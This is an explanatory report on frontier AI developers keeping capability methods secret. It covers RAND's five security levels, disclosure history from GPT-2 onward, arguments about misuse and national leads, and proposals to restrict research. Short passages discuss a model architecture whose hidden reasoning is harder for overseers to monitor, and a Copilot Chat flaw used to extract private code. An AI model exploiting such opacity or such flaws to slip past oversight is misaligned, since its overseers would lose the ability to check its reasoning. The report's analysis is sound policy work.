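# Keeping dangerous AI methods secret: safety benefits, concentration of power and loss of outside scrutiny

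## What capability know-how is and how it came to be kept secret

Developers build modern AI models from computing power, data, and methods for turning the two into a working system. Capability know-how means those methods that make AI systems materially better. For most of the field's history, researchers published it in papers that anyone could read and build on. Frontier developers, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train models at or near the highest capability of the day, now keep much of it secret.

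There are safety arguments both for and against secrecy. If a method makes a model good at breaking into computer networks, publishing it makes it available to people who would use it to do so, and even a few months' delay could give defenders time to prepare. But outside researchers cannot study a method they have never seen, regulators struggle to write rules for it, and the company that holds it gains power that few others can check. The balance depends a good deal on what the company withholds, and "keeping it secret" covers several quite different decisions.

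### What counts as know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the American non-profit research organisation RAND, gives a usable definition of capability know-how, which it calls "algorithmic insights". The term covers any new technique, method or piece of design knowledge that makes AI systems materially more efficient, more capable or easier to deploy, including both the idea and its working implementation. It excludes chips, raw data and the finished model. It also excludes general knowledge that is already public, unless a company has built that knowledge into a proprietary implementation.

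They sort these methods by stage: pretraining, post-training or inference. Pretraining is the long first phase, in which a language model learns to predict the next word across a very large amount of text. An example of a pretraining method is the transformer, the network design behind most large language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. It relates all the words of a passage to one another at once, while older designs worked through them in sequence, so it makes good use of chips that do many calculations in parallel. Post-training shapes the model afterwards, usually at much lower cost. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), for example, people judge a model's answers, and further training makes it more likely to give the kind they prefer. Inference means running the finished model. In speculative decoding, an inference method, a small, fast model drafts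 the next few words and the large model checks them, which produces answers sooner.

From 2012 to 2023, the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months as methods improved. Over a year that compounds to a factor of 2^(12/8), or about 2.8, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues round to three. A group that obtained a year's worth of new methods would therefore gain, on average, roughly as much as it would from tripling its computing power. But laboratories published much of what they found for most of that period, so the figure estimates the value of better methods and is only weak evidence of what a company gains by hiding them.

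Some methods are much easier to hide than others, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues name four properties that make the difference:

- **Complexity.** One person can memorise a trick that fits into a few lines of pseudocode. A training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines is much harder to carry off.
- **Access.** The more engineers and contractors who need a method to do their jobs, the more people there are who could leak it.
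- **Medium.** A method may live in code, in design documents, in slides for the management or only in somebody's head, and each calls for a different kind of theft. Often it lives in all of them at once.
- **Observability.** Outsiders can sometimes infer a method from a model's outputs, its speed or its benchmark scores. Other methods leave no visible trace.

A method's worth to whoever takes it also depends on its transferability and shelf life. Transferability is how easily the method carries over to other models, chips and tasks. Shelf life is how long it stays valuable. Shelf life ends when the field moves on and the method becomes obsolete, or when another group arrives at the same method on its own (independent discovery). A method can give its owner an edge that lasts from a few weeks to years.

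Bulkier methods are easier to guard, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues find no strong relation between a method's bulk and its value. The attention mechanism used in the transformer is among the most valuable methods, and participants in their workshop thought that such an idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. This is the opinion of twenty specialists consulted during and after a single workshop in May 2025, and nobody has measured it. It is still plausible, and it is why the researchers, who propose five levels of security for know-how, treat protecting it as a different kind of problem from guarding a model.

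### Stealing a model and stealing a method

The obvious thing to steal from an AI company is a model's weights, the file of learned numbers that makes up a trained network. A thief who has the weights and suitable hardware can run the model at once, and can alter it by further training, without doing any of the research that produced it. A stolen method does not include a model to run, but it lets the thief build models, and it can improve the next generation and every one after it.

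Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider some methods more valuable strategically than any single model, and they give RLHF as an example. A rival that had obtained the core techniques before their inventors published them would not have had a usable model, but it could have made any language model it trained far more usable and better behaved. That advantage would have compounded from one model to the next.

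The advantage depends on what else the thief has. A training recipe is of little use to someone without the chips, data and engineers to carry it out, though they could still sell it to someone who has them. For pretraining, then, the main worry is broadly that terrorists and criminals will steal weights and that states and large companies will steal methods. But some post-training and inference techniques cost little to apply. Anyone can download the weights of some quite capable models (open-weight models), and a small team that learned a powerful technique of this kind could apply it to one of them without paying for a full training run. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues single out these two categories of technique for this reason. The two kinds of theft also overlap, because a thief who examines stolen weights can sometimes work out part of the method behind them.

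### Five separate disclosures

A developer makes at least five separate choices about how open a model is, although people often describe models simply as open or closed. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), published with what was then the company's most capable model, is a convenient example because OpenAI stated explicitly what it was leaving out.

| What a developer can disclose | What outsiders get from it | What OpenAI did with GPT-4 |
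|---|---|---|
| That a capability exists | Knowledge of what the system can do | Yes: a long list of test results, among them a simulated bar exam with a score around the top 10% of test takers |
| Evidence on its safety | The risks found, the tests run, the flaws that remain | In part: a "system card" covering disinformation, cybersecurity and other risks, and the measures taken against them |
| The method in outline | The general kind of technique | Yes, in a few sentences: a transformer, pretrained to predict the next word, then RLHF |
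| The full recipe with code | Enough for another laboratory to attempt the same result | No: nothing further on architecture, size, hardware, computing power, data construction or training method |
| The weights | The model itself, to run and to alter | No: customers paid to use the model on OpenAI's terms |

The boundaries between the rows are not sharp. For example, OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss (a measure of the model's prediction error) from much smaller training runs, which used at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. It published the form of the curve it fitted, *L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*, where *L* is the loss, *C* the computing power, and *c* the part of the error that no amount of computing power removes. It did not explain the engineering that made its training runs so predictable. Competitors learned that such forecasts were possible at that scale,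 which is useful to know, but they had to work out the engineering themselves.

Developers also don't have to follow the table's order. Many companies release weights but say little about how they trained them, and in 2019 OpenAI did nearly the reverse.

### From publishing to withholding

Companies have had three kinds of reason for keeping methods secret. The commercial reason is that rivals would copy the method. The misuse reason is that some member of the public would use the capability to do harm. The national-security reason is that a hostile state would gain ground, or that the capability bears on a country's defences. Any of these can explain a company's silence, so it matters who stated which reason.

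OpenAI's founders expected early on that they would publish less as they got closer to their goal. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and later the company's chief scientist, told Elon Musk in an email that at that point it would "make sense to start being less open". Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange when Musk sued it, and Fortune (2024) dates the email to 2016. Sutskever worried that open-sourcing everything would make it easy for someone unscrupulous, with a great deal of hardware, to build an unsafe system. For the time being, though, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy because it helped with recruitment.

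By 2018 the debate had spread to computer science as a whole. Axios' *Computer science's public safety question* reported that Brent Hecht of Northwestern University wanted researchers to publish potentially harmful work together with a discussion of possible remedies, while Jack Clark of OpenAI thought that in rare cases they should not publish it at all. Clark granted that this would set research back but thought it was justified. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested that one reason to withhold a finding is that it is hard to discover but easy to reproduce. A middle course was to publish results but withhold the code or training data.

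OpenAI took something like that middle course in February 2019 with GPT-2, a language model of 1.5 billion parameters (another word for weights). *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was releasing a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model, but withholding the dataset, the training code and the full weights because people could use such a model to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate spam and abuse. That May, OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions step by step while research partners studied the largest ones. According to MIT Technology Review, the first public version was 8% of the full size and the next about a quarter. OpenAI released the full model in November.

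Histories of AI secrecy usually start with GPT-2, though hardly any of the know-how behind it was secret. The paper described the method, and OpenAI called the model a direct scale-up of its predecessor, with over ten times the parameters and training data. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many would do so at first and to gain time for discussion. It also said that nobody could control research into the underlying techniques without slowing AI as a whole.

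When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it kept the method secret too. Its technical report gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*, reports an interview that week in which Sutskever said the secrecy was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason to limit such information later, once models had capabilities that could easily do great harm. This is one man's account, but he was the chief scientist and he put the less flattering motive first, so it deserves some weight whenever a company presents an unpublished method as a safety measure. OpenAI also said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on how to balance these reasons against the scientific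 value of openness.

Google later adopted the same practice. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing seven current and former Google DeepMind scientists, reported that the laboratory had made it harder to publish through stricter vetting and more bureaucracy (The Next Web, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Passages excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) describe a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI and quote a current researcher: "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." The claim that the motive was commercial comes from unnamed staff, not from the company. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, the same scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing its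 own models performing worse, as well as work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's. If they were right, DeepMind was withholding for commercial reasons not only methods but also evidence about how well models work, some of which outsiders need to judge a model's safety.

### Practice in 2026

By the spring of 2026, leading AI developers normally kept their training methods secret. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026) reports that Stanford University's annual AI Index found the most advanced models to be the least transparent, with developers disclosing little about how they had trained them. Companies still publish a good deal about their models' capabilities, some information about safety, and little about their methods.

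Anthropic's handling of Claude Mythos Preview that April fits the pattern. The company announced the model and published a system card, but gave access only to a small group of partners. Its stated reason was the risk of misuse, because in its own tests Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser. The partners were to use the model to find their own weaknesses before attackers did. A Bloomberg article, republished in Ukrainian by iPress as *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, pointed to other possible motives. Mythos was expensive to run when the company could barely meet demand for its existing products, and restricting it made it harder for Chinese firms to copy by distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, expected the best models to stay private for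 a mixture of such reasons. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason influenced the decision, and quite possibly Anthropic could not say precisely either.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, is a harder case because the unpublished method itself bears on safety. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that an innovative technique had improved the model's performance and would also make it reveal less of its "thinking". Other reports called the technique recurrent depth. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* explains that an ordinary transformer passes each word through a fixed stack of perhaps a hundred layers. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model writes out an intermediate result as text, called a chain of thought, and reads it back in for another pass. With recurrence, the intermediate result goes back through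 the layers as a list of thousands of numbers, which people can't yet read the way they read a chain of thought.

OpenAI was fairly open about the consequence for monitoring. Mint's *Caution*, an opinion piece critical of the company, notes that OpenAI itself said Astra was harder to monitor than the previous model. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist said the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. OpenAI researchers later studied why reasoning had become harder to follow between GPT-5 and Astra and, Inc. Russia reports, attributed this partly to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computing power. OpenAI was less open about the design itself. *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* (Raschka, 2026), an explanation for engineers published days after the launch, treated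 Astra's architecture as rumour and used published research on similar networks to show how it might work.

Sometimes a company has disclosed little beyond the first row of the table. In October OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model that it had not released. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that the company included the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing power, but not the prompts. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating claims about how easily the model had produced the results as unverified until others could replicate them. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that later that month the company claimed a proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, and left the 1,147 pages with a committee of five physicists, who wanted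 to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. These are secrets about a model's products, and the wish to avoid publishing errors is not one of the usual motives for secrecy.

In 2026, developers again gave a commercial reason for keeping the methods themselves secret. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль вместо безопасности*, which cites a Reuters story, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought some control over what independent safety evaluators publish about their models because they feared exposing trade secrets and technical work to competitors.

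In these episodes, the national-security motive came mainly from people outside the companies. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that stolen know-how could let an adversary make years of progress in much less time and lower the barriers to dangerous capabilities, though they take no position on which methods anyone should protect. The American government has gone further with finished models. Hashim, drawing on several press reports in *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, recounts that in June 2026 the White House told OpenAI to hold back the public release of GPT-5.6 because of cyber risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff that the government would approve access customer by customer for the time being, and that he had told officials this was not the company's preferred long-term arrangement. The reported restriction applied to who could use the model, and OpenAI could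 still decide what to publish about how it had trained GPT-5.6.

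## The case for keeping dangerous methods with a few developers

The safety argument for withholding a method has five premises, and each needs its own evidence.

1. Some methods make it easier to acquire a capability for mass harm. To support this, researchers would have to test what people can do in a dangerous field with and without the method. A higher score on general benchmarks is not enough.
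2. Some people would use that capability. The evidence must show that such people exist and that know-how is what they lack, because secrecy does nothing to stop somebody whose real difficulty is money or materials.
3. Nobody can undo publication. This is close to obvious for a method that only one company holds, but it matters less if the method is already circulating.
4. Secrecy delays the people in question. This takes an estimate of how soon they would get the method anyway, through a leak or independent discovery.
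5. The delay prevents harm worth more than it costs. This takes an estimate of the attacks that the delay averts or weakens, and another of the research, competition and oversight lost in the meantime.

The argument can justify withholding only particular methods, so a company that publishes nothing needs a further reason.

Evidence for the second premise is thin. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000. The attack shows that a private group may want mass casualties and may get quite far with limited expertise. But it is one case from thirty years ago, and we can't infer from it how many such groups exist now, or how many of them could use a training method for language models. The paper also reports that some AI systems without safeguards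 already beat experts on several virology benchmarks. That finding is relevant to the first premise, but it concerns finished models and doesn't show how much any single method contributed.

The third premise is better supported. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, point out that a developer who has openly released a system cannot take it back, even if severe harm follows. A published method is at least as hard to withdraw, since readers can remember it. Theft is less final because, as Scher (2026) observes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a state that has stolen a secret can keep it from spreading further.

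Whether the last two premises hold depends on how long the methods stay secret and what people do in that time. Helen Toner, a policy researcher who thinks nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse, values such a delay mainly because it gives people time to build defences.

### Denying terrorists and staying ahead of rivals

People who favour secrecy may want to deny a capability to terrorists and criminals, or to keep a lead over a rival state or company. They often argue for both, but the two aims call for different levels of security and can conflict.

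Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang defend the first aim. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote. They name model weights and research ideas as the core sensitive information in AI, but say much more about weights. They want security good enough to keep out well-funded terrorists and to stop employees who would release secrets out of conviction. They don't think companies should try to keep out the most capable states. That could take years, and American companies would lose much of their talent, because at most of them a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals.

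They also think such an attempt would be dangerous. They expect great powers to sabotage any AI project that looks like a bid for dominance, and they expect the threat of sabotage to hold everyone back, roughly as nuclear deterrence does. They therefore reject a government crash programme to reach superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) before anyone else. They would rather the superpowers competed over chip and drone manufacturing than have one of them try to be the only state with capable AI.

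In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should keep its most important AI methods from China. He thought this was more urgent than guarding model weights, because laboratories were already developing the methods that future systems would need. He estimated that better algorithms yield a gain of about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold. At that rate, a two-year lead is worth ten times the computing power and a four-year lead a hundred times, which is the range he gave for the value of well-kept secrets. He guessed that American export controls on chips raised Chinese laboratories' computing costs only about threefold. These are an advocate's forecasts, and they assume that American laboratories would be years ahead if nobody stole from them.

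Aschenbrenner thought companies could protect these secrets, since perhaps only dozens of people at a laboratory need the key details of any one breakthrough. Companies could vet and monitor those people and keep them apart from other staff. He noted that quantitative trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. He thought private companies could protect their secrets from ordinary economic espionage, but would need the government's help against an all-out effort by Chinese intelligence. That would involve security clearances for staff, research offices built to the standard for classified work, and data centres cut off from outside networks.

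Aschenbrenner answered the objection that all this would slow American research by arguing that it is better to move at 90% of the speed and keep a national advantage than to move at full speed and have no advantage because rivals immediately steal everything. The real choice is probably less stark, because some secrets would leak despite tighter security, and thieves would miss some without it. He was more convincing about why companies underinvest in security. A company that accepts a 10% slowdown on its own falls behind its competitors, even if the country would benefit from all of them accepting it.

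He also warned of terrorists and rogue states. Security that can keep out Chinese intelligence will presumably keep out a terrorist group too, but it is much stronger than stopping terrorists requires, and on Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's account the extra security does harm. They rely on mutual threats of sabotage to keep the peace. For that to work, Barnett and Scher (2025) explain in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, laboratories need security strong enough to stop private groups but weak enough for states to see each other's progress. This account of deterrence therefore rules out laboratories that no foreign state can see into.

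Neither aim gives one American company much reason to hide a method from another, except that each additional holder could leak it. When a company keeps a method from a competitor in the same city, its motive is more likely commercial.

### A lead as time for safety work

There is also a safety argument for the second aim. A developer with a large enough lead can slow down when its systems become dangerous and work on making them safe without being overtaken. Aschenbrenner says a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, while one to two months would leave none.

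A lead improves safety only if the leading developer knows it is ahead, spends the extra time on safety rather than on extending its lead, and makes enough progress before that time runs out. Secrecy helps with none of these and makes the first harder, because a developer cannot easily tell how close its rivals are when they are secretive too.

The lead may also be short. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. They think making superintelligence safe could take decades, and that even a five-year pause might not be enough. Someone who expects the problem to be easier will value six months more. Nobody has shown how much time better secrecy would add.

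Barnett and Scher compare a world much like the present one, in which governments mostly leave AI companies alone, with a secretive American national project of the kind Aschenbrenner describes. They judge that the national project would reduce the risk of misuse from high to low, leave the risk of losing control of AI systems high, and raise the risks of war and lasting authoritarian rule from medium to high. These ratings are informal and cover much more than secrecy, and Barnett and Scher want neither option. Still, the ratings show how someone can accept the argument about terrorists but reject the argument about a lead.

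### Restricting the research itself

Barnett and Scher work on technical governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose main concern is that advanced AI could cause human extinction. They share the worry about dangerous methods spreading, but they don't want a few developers to keep using them either. They favour an international halt to frontier AI development that includes restrictions on know-how.

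Their agenda, which gives the views of their team and not of MIRI as a whole, says that governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of high-risk methods. It also calls for strong security to prevent theft of these methods, and suggests that this is more neglected than security for model weights. One reason for these measures is the risk of misuse. Another is that spreading even a harmless AI system can be dangerous if it helps with AI research, because more groups can then work at the frontier and it becomes harder to get all of them to stop.

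Barnett and Scher leave open which methods those are. They suggest that developers might rank methods by how much computing power each one saves. Such a ranking would identify the most valuable methods in general, which may not be the ones that help a terrorist most. Barnett and Scher also note that AI companies know the methods best, but that outsiders may have better incentives to judge them without bias.

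Six months later, Scher and colleagues put the idea into a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, monitor those between 10^22 and 10^24, and prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence. They concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but propose it because limits on computing power become less effective as methods improve. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today will take fewer than 10^22 in a little over four years, and the treaty requires no approval or monitoring below that level.

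Some progress comes in jumps, too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of ordinary progress. They worry especially about a future method that makes much better use of fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) or of inference, because it could arrive with little warning. They also worry that somebody will find a way to build AI that differs from today's neural networks and needs far less computing power.

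*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, which Scher published in June 2026, examines how governments could check that others were obeying such a ban. It catalogues 28 possible mechanisms and takes no position on which research to prohibit. Several apply directly to secret methods. Inspectors could review papers before publication and examine the code of training runs on monitored computers for unfamiliar techniques. Examining code would not reveal a method that someone developed secretly on a few chips, but it could catch them when they tried to use it on a large scale.

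Scher's list of mechanisms also includes keeping existing methods from spreading. He expects this to delay prohibited projects at first by limiting them to what the open-source community knows, which is perhaps several months behind the frontier. It would not provide continuing assurance that those projects had stopped advancing. He also warns that governments could use some of the mechanisms for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

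### When only the method is missing

One objection to the first premise is that a method is of little use without computing power, data and skill. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves provide some evidence for this objection. They report a correlation of over 95% between the computing power that went into a model and its performance on standard benchmarks, and they conclude that controls on chips substantially limit what rogue actors can do. If so, keeping methods secret may add little protection.

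The objection is largely right for pretraining methods. A terrorist group could sell the recipe or, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest, use part of it to close a particular gap in its abilities. The computing power the recipe requires also falls every year. But these replies show only that the recipe has some value to such a group.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 pretraining innovations used in two well-known open-weight models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers could have developed half of them with no more than eight H100 chips, a standard AI processor. Eight cost around $250,000 in 2025, based on Scher and colleagues' price for sixteen. But training a frontier model with a method takes vastly more hardware than discovering it, so the finding can exaggerate the danger from small groups. It gives little support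 to the first premise, and it weakens the fourth, because cheap discovery makes independent discovery likelier. However, according to Scher, many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who receives a leaked method that a company has already proved at scale avoids some very expensive tests.

The objection is much weaker against cheap post-training and inference methods. A small team can apply one to an open-weight model on rented chips, so the method may be the only thing it lacks. Chip controls don't restrict a project that small. The model's developer can't monitor or cut off people who run their own copies, and those people can remove its safeguards. If one competent enthusiast applies the method and shares the improved model, people without the skill to do so themselves can download it.

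In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) tried to measure how much such methods add. They reviewed five kinds of published technique: letting a model use tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, building software around the model to organise its work, generating several answers and selecting the best, and generating better data for further training. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain. A technique has a gain of five if it improves a model's score as much as using five times the training compute would. Most techniques had gains above five and some above twenty, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

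Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth of frontier training compute at roughly fivefold a year, or about fifteenfold when combined with the threefold gain from better algorithms. At those rates, a fivefold gain would bring a downloaded model about seven months closer to the frontier (log 5/log 15 of a year), and a twentyfold gain would bring it about thirteen months closer. This is rough arithmetic, and it holds only for the tasks that a technique improves. Davidson and colleagues also compared existing results on ordinary benchmarks and ran no experiments. Developers have since built many such techniques into their models, so the same gains may not be available again.

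Even so, cheap post-training and inference methods are the best candidates for secrecy under the first premise, but the features that make them so also weaken the fourth. Davidson and colleagues found that these methods are relatively cheap to develop as well as to apply, and anyone with a downloaded model can experiment. If a small team could use a method to dangerous effect, another small team could often discover it.

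### Methods that help everybody

The other objection to the first premise is that most methods improve both good and bad uses. A technique that makes a model reason better will help vaccine researchers as well as poisoners. Anderljung and Hazell cite a case involving a finished system, where researchers used a drug-discovery model to propose over 40,000 potential toxins. They call the resulting dilemma the "Misuse-Use Tradeoff". Interventions earlier in the chain from capability to harm tend to block more legitimate use, and withholding a general training method comes very early.

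Hendrycks and colleagues reply that in some fields, attackers gain more than defenders when both have the same capability. In biology, an engineered pathogen could spread faster than anyone could develop a treatment. Power grids and water systems often run old software that their operators cannot easily update, sometimes for decades, and an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw. They accept that the balance is different for frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, and they favour spreading technology widely where defenders have the advantage. Scher and colleagues add that even where defence eventually wins, attackers will probably have the new capability for a period before defenders catch up.

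These replies are persuasive for pathogens and old infrastructure, but harder to apply to methods. A method that improves general reasoning improves it in every field, so a developer cannot publish it for browser security while withholding it for biology.

Anderljung and Hazell argue that restricting a capability is most justified when the harm from misuse would be especially severe, when other measures do not work well enough alone, and when the restriction can be targeted. They wrote these conditions for restrictions on AI systems, but the same conditions help in judging whether to withhold a method. A general method that someone could apply to open-weight models may well meet the first two. Monitoring and customer checks work for a model that a company runs on its own servers, but fail once people have their own copy. However, withholding such a method is poorly targeted, because it keeps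 every outside researcher from studying and building on it, whatever their intentions.

A company can keep a training technique secret and still sell the resulting model, with safeguards, to hospitals and software firms, so the public keeps many of the good uses. How much the public benefits depends on whether the company offers the model, to whom and at what price, and the company alone decides this when the method is secret.

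## How long secrecy lasts and what the delay is worth

A company that withholds a dangerous method has to assume that others will eventually have it or something as good, so the company gains only time.

### How methods get out

Outsiders can steal a method, hire someone who knows it, get an employee to talk about it, work it out from the finished product, train their own model on the product's outputs, or discover the method themselves. Security can prevent much of the theft and some of the leaks through departing staff and careless talk, but it can't prevent independent discovery.

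Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to steal a method, from ordinary hacking to an armed break-in. An earlier RAND study on protecting model weights supplied 38 of them. The other six are specific to methods, and most are included because a method can be so small. For example, someone who photographs a whiteboard through a window may capture an idea, though not a file of weights. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology even recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a crisp packet, vibrating with the sound.

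Simple methods may be enough to steal a secret. The experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought even an amateur with a few days and $1,000 could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, gullible staff or former employees. A company's own AI tools are another weak point. A coding assistant that can read all the company's code may show a secret method to an employee who isn't allowed to see it. In 2025, researchers demonstrated a flaw in GitHub's Copilot Chat that let attackers extract code from other people's private repositories.

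The experts worried most about people leaking secrets. Engineers who move to a competitor take whatever they remember, and may not know which parts of it were secret. A skilled questioner can learn a good deal at a conference, because AI researchers are used to discussing their work openly and can't always tell a trade secret from publishable knowledge. Non-disclosure agreements help, but a company will struggle to prove that a former employee's good idea belonged to the company.

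Outsiders can also learn about a secret method from a product on the market. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Outsiders could easily notice the general idea and start trying to reproduce it. With distillation, a copier can gain some of a stronger model's capability without understanding the method.

Independent discovery limits how long even perfect security can keep a method secret. Suppose, for illustration, that a method would leak after 12 months on average if nobody else discovered it, and that somebody else would discover it after 12 months on average if it never leaked. If each event is equally likely in any month and neither affects the other, the two rates add, and the secret lasts 1/(1/12 + 1/12) = 6 months on average. A company that stopped every leak would extend that average to only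 12 months, because others would still discover the method.

### What strong security asks of researchers

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used their May 2025 workshop to work out what it would take to stop leaks. Ten of the 20 experts came to San Francisco for two days, and the other ten contributed separately. The experts rated how feasible each attack was for attackers of different strength and how well the defences would work, and the researchers used the differences to adjust five proposed security levels. Only one of the 20 was included for expertise in AI research, and most of the others worked in security. The study is therefore a better guide to how methods leak than to how much the precautions would slow research.

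| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | Ordinary computer security, including intrusion detection |
| 2 | A professional hacker with a few weeks and up to $10,000 | Teams share sensitive work only with people who need it; staff get security training and exit procedures |
| 3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or a disloyal employee | Formal compartments with codewords, background checks, monitoring for unusual behaviour, no personal devices for research |
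| 4 | A state-backed team of 100 with a year and up to $10 million | Isolated networks, separate encryption for each compartment, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | A leading state's top-priority operation, with 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion | Physically separate sites, government-style clearances, no remote work on secret methods |

The main principle is compartmentalisation, which means each person sees only the part of the company's secret knowledge they need for their work. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think many developers may already meet levels 1 and 2, and that an ordinary company could reach level 3, though staff would notice the restrictions.

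Level 4 would change daily life in a laboratory. Researchers would leave their phones outside secure rooms, which would have no Wi-Fi, and could open the most sensitive material only with a second person present. They could not use cloud-based coding assistants and would need approval for foreign travel. Those with access to the most sensitive methods would have to report any relationship that might expose them to pressure. The company would search people on their way out, review papers and social media posts that touched on sensitive work, and plant slightly altered versions of its secrets to trace leaks.

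At level 5, researchers could discuss a secret method only in approved places and would work in a single top compartment. They might have to live on site. They would need clearance from one country, and the method would not be routinely shared with foreign nationals. This would be drastic for American companies, because many of their researchers are Chinese nationals. Even then, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues claim only that such a system could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

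In an imagined example, a researcher called Dr Chen needs to know how another team's training recipe depends on its data. In a company without compartments, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel. At level 2, the other team's leader gives her a summary. At level 5, she doesn't know who works on the recipe, so she sends her question through an administrative office whose staff have no clearance for technical content. Two people write a summary, a security officer reviews it, and she receives it on a removable drive. This procedure makes spying very hard, but it also obstructs AI researchers like Dr Chen, who often need to combine ideas from several areas.

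The experts mostly agreed that strong security was necessary against strong attackers and that it was expensive, but they disagreed about whether it was worth the price. The buildings and clearances for level 5 can also take years to arrange, so a company that discovers a dangerous method next month will have to protect it with whatever security it has already built.

### How far open models trail

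Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have no measurements of how long the advantage from a secret method usually lasts. The nearest substitute is the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones. In May 2026, Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many benchmarks. In October 2025, Epoch AI had put the average at three months.

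The real lag may be longer. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public benchmarks with private ones and concluded that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also cautioned that private benchmarks may overstate it, because the people who run them often use open models through outside hosting companies, which may degrade the models' performance.

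For cyber tasks alone, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in July 2026 that open-weight models lagged closed ones by four to seven months. It tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June. The model did about as well as a closed model from February on narrow tasks, and it matched one from the previous November on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that require a longer series of steps. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for earlier open-weight models, and The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's warning that defenders now have less time to prepare. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put the cyber lag at six to seven months in October, using a newer Z.ai model and a different index, so the trend is less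 certain than the warning suggests.

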